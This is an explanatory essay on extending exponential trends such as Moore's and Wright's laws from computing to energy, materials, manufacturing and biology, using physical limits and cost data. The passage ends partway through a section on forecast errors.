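# Extending exponential trends from computing into energy, materials, manufacturing and biology

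## What does it mean to extend an exponential trend into another domain?

Technology forecasters estimate what a technology will cost, or how well it will perform, some years from now. One of their standard methods is extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and continuing it. The most famous success of this method is in computing. The average microprocessor held 2,308 transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. Investors, engineers and futurists have since expected solar panels, batteries, new materials, factories and genetic technologies to improve in the same way. Whether that is reasonable depends on what exactly they assume will carry over from computing.

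### Constant percentage change

A quantity follows an exponential trend when it changes by the same percentage every year. A device that costs $100 and gets 20% cheaper each year costs $80 after one year, $64 after two, $51.20 after three and about $10.70 after ten. The price falls by fewer dollars each year. After five years it is still about $33, but someone who saw only the first year and expected the price to keep falling by $20 a year would predict that the device would be free by then.

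The halving time is how long a quantity takes to fall by half, which is 3.1 years at a decline of 20% a year. The doubling time is the equivalent for a growing quantity. Neither depends on the starting level, so at that rate a fall from $100 to $50 takes as long as a fall from $10 to $5.

Exponential trends are easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from $100 to $10 is as tall as the step from $10 to $1. A quantity that changes by a constant percentage each year appears as a straight line on this scale. The transistor counts above rose about 25-million-fold in fifty years, which is 24.6 doublings, or one every 2.03 years.

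Modest differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in growth. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in a decade, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the forecast now known as Moore's law. His paper, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), plotted the number of components on whichever chip had the lowest cost per component, rather than speed or price. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but more complicated chips fail more often in manufacture, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which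 would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew the trend line through five data points.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that chip complexity had doubled about every year, as he had forecast in 1965. He lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade because clever circuit layout, one source of the gains, could contribute little more. Popular accounts often credit the two-year figure to the 1965 paper.

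Later researchers widened the rule from components on a chip to the cost of almost anything. Their usual measure is unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of what a technology delivers, such as a watt of solar panel capacity or one sequenced genome. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, use a general form that amounts to

cost = c₀ · exp(−mt)

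where c₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then and m sets the speed of the decline. The yearly fall is 1 − exp(−m), so m = 0.223 gives the 20% of the example above, and the halving time is 0.693/m. Time is the only input. If the formula held literally, cost would fall at the same speed whether companies built a hundred new factories or none, and Nagy and colleagues accordingly describe it as a view of progress as inexorable.

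### Wright's law

Three decades before Moore, Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, had published a rule in which production does the work that time does in Moore's. As Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recounts, Wright plotted the cost of each airplane against its place in the production sequence and got a straight line once both axes were logarithmic. In symbols,

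cost = c₀ · X^(−b)

where X is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far, and c₀ is the cost of the first unit. Replace X with 2X and the cost becomes 2^(−b) times what it was, whatever X happened to be. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore removes the same share of the cost. That share is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Mishina studies the B-17 bombers that Boeing built at its main plant in Seattle during the Second World War. A simple fit to the labour hours per airframe gives b = 0.472, and 2^(−0.472) is 0.721, so hours fell 27.9% with each doubling. Mishina regards this fit as biased, so the figure is more useful as an example of the arithmetic than as a measurement. Cost estimators often quote the percentage that remains after a doubling instead of the reduction. In *Unit Formulation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, an "80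 percent" slope means that the second unit costs 80% of the first and the fourth costs 80% of the second, which is a learning rate of 20%, with b = 0.322.

Doublings get harder to come by. One extra unit takes a factory from its first to its second, but the doubling after unit 1,000 takes another thousand. A steady yearly fall in cost therefore needs production that keeps growing by a steady percentage. Suppose it does, so that X = A · exp(gt), where A is the cumulative total at the start and g its growth rate. Putting this into Wright's formula gives

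cost = c₀ · A^(−b) · exp(−bgt)

which is Moore's law with m = bg. Nagy and colleagues credit this observation to Sahal, and they tested it on 62 technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every one, and the measured values of b lay close to m/g. Past data therefore do little to show which law is the right one.

Extrapolating cost by time can give a very different forecast from Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. With a learning rate of 20% and cumulative production that doubles every three years, cost falls about 7% a year. If production then slows and the next doubling takes ten years, Wright's law gives a fall of about 2% a year, while extrapolating by time still gives 7%.

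Falling prices could also cause higher production, since people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer looked for a case where low prices could not have caused the demand, and found one in American military production during the Second World War. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, they found that prices fell as wartime production experience accumulated, and fell more slowly once the war ended. This is decent evidence that production itself lowers cost, at least for goods that factories were learning to make in a hurry.

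Wright's law is now applied well beyond its original scope. Lafond and colleagues point out that Wright's claim concerned a given model of airplane at a given plant. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only better manufacture of a fixed design, whereas Moore followed a series of new designs. Forecasters now routinely plot the cost of solar panels against the world's entire output, which spans many factories and several generations of panel. This may well work, but the learning rate then measures much more than workers and engineers getting better at one job.

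### S-curves

Many forecasters expect growth in any one technology to level off eventually. The usual picture is an S-curve, which Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, describes as very slow growth, then very rapid growth, then a flattening as the process nears its ceiling. S-curves were the most widely used shape among the studies that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviewed, and the logistic curve is one of the two most popular versions:

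performance = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint of the climb and k is the initial growth rate. At any moment the growth rate equals k times the fraction of the climb that remains. It is 99% of its initial value at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10% and 50% at the halfway point. Data from the first tenth of the climb therefore look almost exactly like an exponential, and with ordinary measurement noise, forecasters can learn almost nothing from them about where the ceiling is.

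A series of S-curves can nevertheless add up to an exponential. Suppose each technology tops out at ten times the performance of the one before, and a successor takes over every ten years. Each technology levels off, but the best one available improves tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years. In Kurzweil's account, computing grew this way as machines went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and each new approach continued the growth as the last one slowed. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which is critical of Kurzweil, calls this "a cascade of S-curves".

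When a trend is made up of successive technologies, its growth rate depends on how much each one improves on the last and how often a new one arrives. If successors with the same improvements arrive every twenty years instead of every ten, the doubling time goes from three years to six, and if no successor arrives, growth stops. The past trend doesn't guarantee another successor. Computing has had successors, but a forecaster who expects them in a field such as steel or fermentation needs some reason to think that replacements exist there too.

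Researchers disagree about whether S-curves describe technologies over long periods. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports that S-curves fit only short stretches of data and that the long-run record is exponential. The essay *Moore's Law, past and future* argues instead that exponential improvement in a single technology never lasts and that continued progress needs new technologies to take over. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what counts as one technology. Engineers eventually could not shrink the flat transistor any further, so from 2012 chip makers stood its channel upright in a fin, which let them keep shrinking it. Progress follows an S-curve if we track only the flat transistor, but the exponential trend continues through the change if we track the chip.

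### Four things a forecaster may carry across

Extending an exponential trend into another domain means assuming that something observed in computing also holds there. Forecasters can carry over the shape of the curve, its rate, its expected duration or the quantity it describes. These are separate assumptions, and one forecast may contain several.

| Carried across | What such a forecast sounds like |
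|---|---|
| Shape | Battery cost will fall by some constant percentage a year, as the cost of computing has. |
| Rate | Battery cost will halve every two years, because transistor counts doubled every two years. |
| Duration | Battery cost will keep falling at today's rate for fifty years, because chips improved for fifty years. |
| Quantity | The number of batteries in use doubles every two years, so battery cost will halve every two years. |

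The most modest extension assumes only that the other domain also follows an exponential, not that it changes at the same rate. People dispute even this. Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, as saying that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", and respond that the costs of all 62 technologies they studied, including beer production, behaved in roughly similar ways. But Our World in Data says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. These positions are closer than they look, because an exponential with a rate near zero is hard to distinguish from no trend.

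Two technologies can both improve exponentially but at different rates. In the formula for general Moore's law, the rate m is a separate number for each technology, so we can't infer the value for batteries from the value for transistors. How long a trend will last also needs separate evidence. Moore's 1965 paper projected only ten years ahead, and the cost series in the database of Nagy and colleagues cover between 10 and 39 years, so the series offer little direct evidence about trends over fifty years.

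The easiest mistake to miss is switching from one quantity to another, because cost, performance and installed base (the total amount of a technology in use) can all plot as straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a technology's installed base doubles every two years, little of it has been retired, and its cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production (a learning rate of 20%). After ten years the base has grown 32-fold, while cost has fallen to about a third of what it was, halving about every six years. A LessWrong commenter, in the discussion under *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, objected that Kurzweil's figures for exponential growth in solar power described installed base, not watts per dollar. Installed base can also grow rapidly because a government pays people to install the technology, with little change in cost.

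Even within computing, people use different quantities to measure the trend. Moore counted components per chip, whereas Kurzweil prefers calculations per second per $1,000, which also reflects improvements in computer design. Saying that "Moore's law" has or hasn't ended means little unless the speaker specifies which quantity they mean.

### Different physics

A domain has different physics from computing when the quantity being forecast is constrained by limits, materials or process times that do not constrain computing. Moore's 1965 paper contains two examples. The first is chemical reactions, where thermodynamic equilibrium often caps the share of ingredients that turn into product. Moore contrasted this with chip manufacturing, where he saw no fundamental obstacle to a yield of 100%, meaning that every device on a chip works. Engineers can remove defects from a chip, but they cannot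 remove the limit set by an equilibrium. The second example comes from electronics itself. Capacitors and inductors store energy in a volume, so shrinking them reduces how much they can store, and Moore expected them to stay large while digital circuits got smaller.

The cost of materials limited how far the price of the B-17 fell. Between September 1941 and August 1944, Boeing and its subcontractors cut the labour in each airframe by 89%, from 142,837 hours to 15,316. The price the government paid fell only 40% between the first and last bombers of the production version, from $242,200 to $144,824. Later planes carried more equipment, which explains part of the gap, but Mishina also notes that materials made up most of the cost of an airplane, and practice on the assembly line does not make aluminium cheaper. Process times are a separate limit, because cells in a culture tank do not divide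 faster when the tank gets cheaper.

Computing also has physical limits. In 1975 Moore named two, the charge on the electron and the atomic structure of matter, and judged them to be still far off. Different physics does not rule out an exponential fall in cost either. A solar panel cannot convert more than 100% of the sunlight it receives into electricity, yet panel prices fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, according to Our World in Data. The limit on efficiency did not stop manufacturers from using cheaper silicon and larger factories. The limit that matters to a forecast is therefore the one that constrains the quantity being forecast, which in this case is price rather than efficiency.

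## Why did computing improve so fast, and which physical limits bind other technologies?

Geometric scaling, which in chips means making the parts smaller, explains much of the rapid improvement that Moore's law describes. Shrinking a transistor improves almost every property that matters in computing, and transistors in 1965 were enormously larger than they needed to be. Most technologies outside computing have neither advantage.

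### What happens when a transistor shrinks

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. Voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow through a strip of silicon, the channel. A thin insulating layer separates the two. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink this switch so that it would still work properly. They divided the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor κ, and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field then stays the same at every corresponding point, so the small transistor behaves like a scaled-down version of the large one. They tested this with κ = 5, shrinking the channel from 5 micrometres to 1, and the current-voltage curves of the two devices nearly matched once they rescaled the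 axes by five.

The typical step from one chip generation to the next was κ = 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012). Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip that costs about the same to make, and the cost per transistor halves. Each one also switches 1.4 times as fast. The energy of one switch is proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by κ and the square of the voltage by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, to about 36% of what it was. The power of the whole chip becomes

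2 (transistors) × 1.4 (speed) × 0.36 (energy per switch) ≈ 1

times its old value. This is Dennard scaling: more transistors, each cheaper and faster, with no extra heat. Designers of engines or aircraft usually have to give up some efficiency to get more speed, but for about thirty years chip designers mostly did not.

### When the power part stopped

The 1974 paper already contained the reason that the scaling it described would end. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. At room temperature, each tenfold cut in the leak requires raising the threshold by at least 60 millivolts. That figure depends on temperature, so it does not shrink with the transistor. Once the threshold cannot go lower, the supply voltage cannot go much lower either without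 making the chip slow.

*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reports that supply voltage fell slowly, if at all, after the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s. Chips were already running hot by then, because designers had been doubling clock speeds with each generation, faster than the transistors alone allowed, and power per unit of area had risen 30-fold. The insulator was a second obstacle, because it leaks badly when it is less than about seven atoms thick. The Shape of Code blog post *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (2026) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when clock speeds stopped rising.

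With the voltage fixed, clock speeds had to stop rising because the power used on the same area would otherwise have doubled every generation. One step of κ = 1.4 cuts the energy per switch only to 71%, while the same area holds twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast.

### What has kept chips improving since

Shrinking itself continued for more than a decade. Chip makers replaced the silicon-oxide insulator with hafnium oxide, which can be thicker for the same effect, and then redesigned the transistor as a fin. By 2020 they were printing circuits with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. *Moore's Law, past and future* reports that density has levelled off markedly since then, and that the industry's roadmap projects density gains after the early 2030s from stacking circuits rather than shrinking them.

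Most of the recent gain in AI chips has come from improvements other than better manufacturing. According to a talk by Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, the company's graphics processors (GPUs) became about 5,000 times faster at AI arithmetic in twelve years, and better manufacturing accounts for only a factor of three (Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*).

The largest factor, 32, comes from using shorter numbers. Multiplying two numbers means combining every digit of one with every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to a quarter, and neural networks can use 4-bit numbers where earlier software used 32-bit ones. Another factor of about 12.5, by the figures in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), comes from instructions that do more at once. Fetching and decoding one instruction takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths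 of a joule), twenty times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single multiply-and-add. An instruction that performs 128 operations spreads that energy over all of them, reducing it to about a fifth of the energy used for the arithmetic. Skipping zeros gives a factor of two, and putting two chips in one package gives another.

These gains are real, but they are a different kind of gain from Dennard scaling. Engineers can cut precision from 32 bits to 4 only once, a 4-bit multiplication is less precise than a 32-bit one, and using two chips takes twice the silicon. Dally says the easy steps are gone, though he still expects several more doublings.

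The energy efficiency of computing has also grown exponentially, but more slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years up to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. (CMOS is the standard kind of silicon circuit.) *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of leading machines rose 34% a year from 2019 to 2025, doubling every 2.4 years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the rate for AI hardware at roughly 40% a year.

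### Systems and markets

Better chips do not automatically make better computers. Suppose a fraction p of a program has to run one step after another and the rest can run on n processors at once. The program then speeds up by

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

which is Amdahl's law. If p is 10%, the speed-up never reaches ten, however many processors the machine has. The steps that will not speed up are a bottleneck. Computing got around it by changing the work: instead of splitting one fixed task, programmers gave each processor its own share of a growing pile of data. Search engines suit this approach, and so does the training of neural networks. Without such work to do, the extra processors that replaced faster clocks would have sat idle.

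The market had to grow as well. By an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, so each generation needs more sales than the last to pay for its factory. People found new uses for cheaper computing quickly enough to supply those sales, which paid for the next round of shrinking. On this view, computing kept improving exponentially because chips, whole systems and the market all advanced together, and a stall in any of them would have stopped the others. Growing sales explain how the industry could afford to keep shrinking transistors, but not why there was still room to shrink them, and many industries with fast-growing sales have not had a Moore's law.

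### Why there was so much room

A bit is a difference between two states, and it has no particular size or energy. A charged capacitor can store one, and so can a hole in a card. If engineers can reliably tell the two states apart, a smaller, weaker signal works as well as a larger one. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy used per operation at about 100 joules in the 1940s and in the picojoule range on modern accelerators, more than a trillion times less.

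There is still a minimum. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least

k · T · ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 3.48 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the figure in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation. Even if each operation had to erase 5,000 bits, the chip would be using some 50,000 times the Landauer minimum.

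No ordinary chip will get that close, so Ho and colleagues estimated a practical limit from the energy used by transistors and wires. A reliable switch needs at least ten times the Landauer energy, and perhaps several hundred times, and a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. Charging a wire takes energy proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage, and the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed since 2007. The researchers repeatedly drew random values for all these quantities from ranges they considered plausible. Their central estimate is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

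The estimate is very uncertain, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold. If efficiency kept rising 34% a year from the H100's release, chips would reach the low end of that range around 2035, the central estimate around 2040, and the high end around 2046.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the floor much higher, at about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule) per operation, which would leave room for only a sevenfold improvement. It cites Ho and colleagues for this figure, but their central estimate works out at 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation. Dally also describes a test chip that uses about 10 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation when half its inputs are zeros, so 100 femtojoules is not a floor, at least for low-precision arithmetic. All of these estimates assume ordinary logic, which loses its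 energy as heat. Reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go lower, but would need very different circuits.

### Technologies that deliver energy, mass or living tissue

Engineers can waste less energy and material in producing a kilowatt-hour of electricity or a tonne of steel, but they cannot reduce the energy or metal in the product itself. The table compares good current performance with the physical limit, in round figures.

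| Technology | What it is measured by | Good value now | Physical limit | Factor left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip, for comparison | 16-bit operations per joule | 1.4 trillion | about 290 trillion (estimated) | about 200 |
| Silicon solar cell | Sunlight turned into electricity | 28% | 33% (Shockley–Queisser) | 1.2 |
| Wind turbine | Wind energy captured by the rotor | 50% | 59% (Betz) | 1.2 |
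| Gas power plant | Heat turned into electricity | 64% | 84% (Carnot) | 1.3 |
| Steel from iron ore | Energy per tonne | 16 gigajoules | 6.6 gigajoules | 2.4 |
| Lithium-ion cell | Energy stored per kilogram | 300 watt-hours | 590 watt-hours | 2 |

Silicon cannot absorb photons below a certain energy, and it turns the excess energy of stronger photons into heat. The Shockley–Queisser limit accounts for these losses and for the light that the cell itself must emit. Silicon's other unavoidable losses lower its ceiling to about 29%, and the best cells are very close to that. The Betz limit exists because air must keep moving past the rotor. A rotor that stopped the wind completely would block the flow, so a turbine can take at most 16/27 of the wind's energy. Carnot's limit is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), and the table assumes gas at 1,600 °C and surroundings at 27 °C. The steel figure is the minimum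 energy needed to remove the oxygen from pure iron oxide. The battery figure, 590 watt-hours, is what graphite and a nickel-rich oxide would store if every lithium ion moved and the casing, electrolyte and metal foils weighed nothing.

This kind of limit applies to a particular design, and a new design can have a higher one. Solar cells that stack a second light-absorbing layer on silicon have passed 34% efficiency, above the limit for silicon alone. But the limit for two layers is around 45%, so they can improve on today's silicon cells by a factor of at most about 1.6. No choice of materials will give a 1,000-fold improvement, because a cell can't deliver more energy than it receives from sunlight.

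Outside chips, geometric scaling mostly means making things larger. A tank twice as large in every dimension holds eight times as much but needs only four times the wall area, which is why chemical plants got bigger. The same geometry works against wind turbines, because a rotor of twice the diameter catches four times the wind but weighs about eight times as much if every part grows in proportion. Enlarging things also reaches its limits sooner than shrinking them. Lengths on chips fell about a hundredfold between Dennard's 5-micrometre channels and modern gates, spaced 48 nanometres apart, whereas a 3-metre tank enlarged a hundredfold would be 300 metres across.

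Processes that use living cells are also limited by how fast the cells divide. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes in good conditions, whereas mammalian cells in culture take about a day. Growing a culture a thousandfold takes ten doublings, which is a little over three hours for the bacteria and ten days for the mammalian cells. The number of cells grows exponentially, but the doubling time stays about the same from year to year because each cell has to build a full copy of itself before it divides. Breeders can select faster strains, within limits. Producers can also raise total output by buying more tanks, but each batch of mammalian cells still occupies a tank for ten days, and the producer has to pay for that time.

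### When many parts have to change together

Physical limits determine where improvement must stop, but they do not explain why a technology may improve slowly while it is still far from its limit. One explanation is that its parts depend on each other, so nobody can improve one without disturbing the rest.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modeled this idea in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009). In their model, a technology consists of components, each with its own cost, and changing one component also changes the costs of the d − 1 others that depend on it. At each step, the model picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and its dependents. It keeps the new costs only if their total is lower than before.

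To see the effect of d, suppose that new costs fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance, and that every component already costs 0.1. A component that can change alone improves in 10% of attempts. If two have to change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens in 2% of attempts. The share falls to 0.45% for three components and about 0.1% for four.

Over many attempts the cost follows

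cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If attempts grow in proportion to cumulative production, this is Wright's law, with b = 1/(γd). Taking γ = 1, the learning rate is 50% when components are independent, 21% when d is 3 and 7% when d is 10. The total number of components drops out of the long-run rate, so a chip with billions of transistors need not improve more slowly than one with thousands.

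In real designs, some components have many more links than others. The components that are hardest to change then become bottlenecks, making up nearly all of the cost as the rest get cheap. In the simulations, a design with a single worst component improved in rare large jumps, while a design with several equally bad ones improved smoothly.

There is a physical reason to expect low d in chips. In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) recount the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument that chips process information at very low power, which lets designers make each circuit draw little power from the one before it and work on the circuits separately. Machines such as engines process power, and to transfer it efficiently, designers have to match each part to the next, so they can't design the parts separately. Unwanted effects such as heat and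 vibration can also be nearly as powerful as the useful output. Weight limits make the parts still more interdependent, because one part then has to do several jobs.

Basnet and Magee also tested the prediction on 27 technologies. They counted six words that suggest conflicts between parts, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", in the 100 most-cited patents of each technology. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count was 0.56, which would account for about a third of the variation. The measure is crude. CT and MRI scanners are complex machines but had some of the lowest counts, so some of the signal may come from how people in different fields write patents.

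The model has weaknesses, several of which McNerney and colleagues point out. It is hard to measure γ separately from d. Real engineers do not search at random, and they often redesign a product so that its parts depend on each other less. The model also sets no minimum cost, so any component can in principle become almost free, which is not true of one made of copper. The model explains why technologies improve at different speeds better than it predicts how cheap any of them will get.

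### Where a physical limit also limits cost

As the price of solar panels showed, a limit on performance limits cost only where cost depends on that performance. For a panel the relation is

cost per watt = cost per square metre / watts per square metre

The Shockley–Queisser limit caps the efficiency of a single-junction solar cell at about 33%. Raising efficiency from 28% to 33% would cut the cost per watt by 15% if a square metre of panel still cost the same to make. The limit does not restrict how far the cost of making that square metre can fall.

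A gas power plant is different because it has to keep buying fuel. At 64% efficiency, it burns 1.56 kilowatt-hours of gas for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. If gas costs 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the fuel for each kilowatt-hour of electricity costs 3.1 cents, and a perfect Carnot engine would only lower that to 2.4 cents. For a given gas price, the Carnot limit therefore sets a minimum cost for the electricity, even if the plant itself were free.

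Chips currently cost much more to buy than to power, which makes them more like solar panels than gas plants. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. An end to gains in energy efficiency would therefore have little effect on the total cost at first. But if the hardware became free and nothing else changed, the total would fall only elevenfold, to the cost of the electricity. Electricity may limit further savings sooner than the price suggests, because the $30,000 includes a large profit margin, and Ho and colleagues note that power costs are becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing the chips.

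*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses their estimate to set a ceiling on computation per dollar of about 100,000 times the present level. That figure compares 4-bit operations at the limit with 16-bit operations today, and using 16-bit operations for both would bring it closer to 10,000 times. *GATE* also assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 1 cent. At today's price the ceiling would be ten times lower, so the eventual price of computing depends partly on how cheaply turbines and solar panels can generate electricity.

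## How fast do technologies outside computing improve?

Physical limits and tightly linked parts are reasons to expect most technologies to improve more slowly than chips. Researchers have estimated the difference from records of performance and cost or, where neither exists, from patents.

### Performance

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and technology, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that the success of microchips has given people false expectations about everything else. American corn yields have risen about 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbine generators rose 1.5% a year over the twentieth century. Between 1881 and 2014, light per watt rose 2.6% a year for indoor lamps and 3.1% for outdoor ones. Smil regards lighting as the most impressive case of progress in the use of electricity. Steelmakers cut the energy needed for a tonne of steel from about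 50 gigajoules in 1950 to under 20 in 2010, a decline of about 1.7% a year. Most of his rates fall between 1.5 and 3% a year, compared with 46% for chips.

Such rates still add up, but slowly. Indoor lamps took 133 years to become about 30 times as efficient. Improvement can also stop. The speed of intercontinental travel rose 5.6% a year between the ocean liners of 1900 and the Boeing 707 of 1958, but airliners have hardly got faster since.

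Most of these figures measure efficiency or speed, which are often close to their physical limits. Smil adds that costs fall at similar rates, but the cost records do not support this as a general rule.

### Cost

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, most of them from a database that Nagy and colleagues had built. The table converts some of the paper's results into yearly percentages.

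| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 44% |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 11% |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% |
| PVC plastic | 23 | 7% |
| Geothermal electricity | 26 | 5% |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | 3% |
| Aluminium | 40 | 2% |

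Apart from DNA sequencing, no technology outside electronics got cheaper by more than 11% a year. The slowest electronic technology, the laser diode, improved nearly three times as fast as polyester. So Gates was right that computing's rate is rare, and Nagy and colleagues were right that many other technologies also improve exponentially, but more slowly. Smil's range of 1.5 to 3% fits beer and aluminium but is too low for solar panels and most of the plastics.

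The chemical rates may overstate how fast the industry improves, because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972 and so cover the post-war boom in plastics but nothing later. Thirteen of the 66 technologies showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, gas pipelines, refined sugar and corn. Corn's yield rose steadily, but its cost moved up and down too much to show a clear trend.

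### Estimates from patents

Records of this kind exist for only a small part of technology. MIT researchers had measured improvement rates for 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. Hardly anyone has measured progress in software or clinical medicine over long periods. Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Chris Magee therefore estimated the missing rates from patents.

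They sorted 97% of US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 domains, each made up of patents that both the US and international classification systems group together. They then calculated how central each domain's patents are in the citation network. A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation chains that link earlier patents to later ones. Among the 30 technologies with measured improvement rates, those with more central patents tended to improve faster. The researchers fitted a curve to these 30 and used it to estimate a rate for every domain. On this curve, raising a domain's average centrality by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises its estimated rate by 86%.

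In the study's 2020 preprint, estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. The published version gives a range of 2% to 216%. In the preprint, 82.7% of domains improve by less than 25% a year, and more than 60% improve by less than 12.5%. The estimates are 13% for batteries and fuel cells, 9% for electric motors, 7% for pharmaceuticals and 6.5% for oil and gas drilling. Only 201 domains improve faster than integrated circuits, which are estimated at 36.5%, and the twenty fastest all involve software.

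These rates are inferred from citations, and the evidence is weakest for the highest ones. A rate of 228.8% a year means that performance more than triples every year, and that field has almost no direct measurements to check the rate against. An average over a domain can also hide fast progress within it. Enzymatic methods of making, detecting and copying biological molecules are estimated to improve by 5.6% a year, although the cost of sequencing, a neighbouring technology, fell by 57% a year in the cost data.

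The patent estimates are higher than Smil's. Only 134 of the 1,757 domains improve by less than 5% a year. The estimates probably differ partly because the patent study gives every domain equal weight, so a small software field counts as much as oil drilling, while Smil chose a few industries that the whole economy depends on. A forecast about steel or grain should rely more on Smil's numbers than on the average patent domain.

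### How well a technology's own record predicts its costs

Even if technologies improve at different rates, each one's rate might stay constant. Nagy and colleagues tested this with hindcasts. They chose a past year, fitted a forecasting rule to the earlier data, forecast the cost in each later year and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year and for all 62 technologies.

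"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compares six rules for predicting costs, including Moore's and Wright's laws. Goddard's law predicts cost from the current year's production, on the theory that costs fall because factories get larger rather than because workers and engineers learn. The other three are Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and a combination of Wright's and Moore's laws.

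Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well, though it was slightly worse at long horizons. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as scale. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fit past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The hindcasts gave Wright's law an advantage by using actual production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

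Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Some of the most predictable technologies were beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium, none of which changes quickly. Errors also grew with the forecast horizon. The researchers measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and the square root of this error rose by about 0.025 for every extra year. For example, using data up to 2009, their central forecast for the cost of residential solar electricity was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

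### Error by horizon and length of record

Farmer and Lafond wanted a formula for how wrong such forecasts will be. Nagy and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 30% dearer than the trend, the line predicts that they will soon return to it. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

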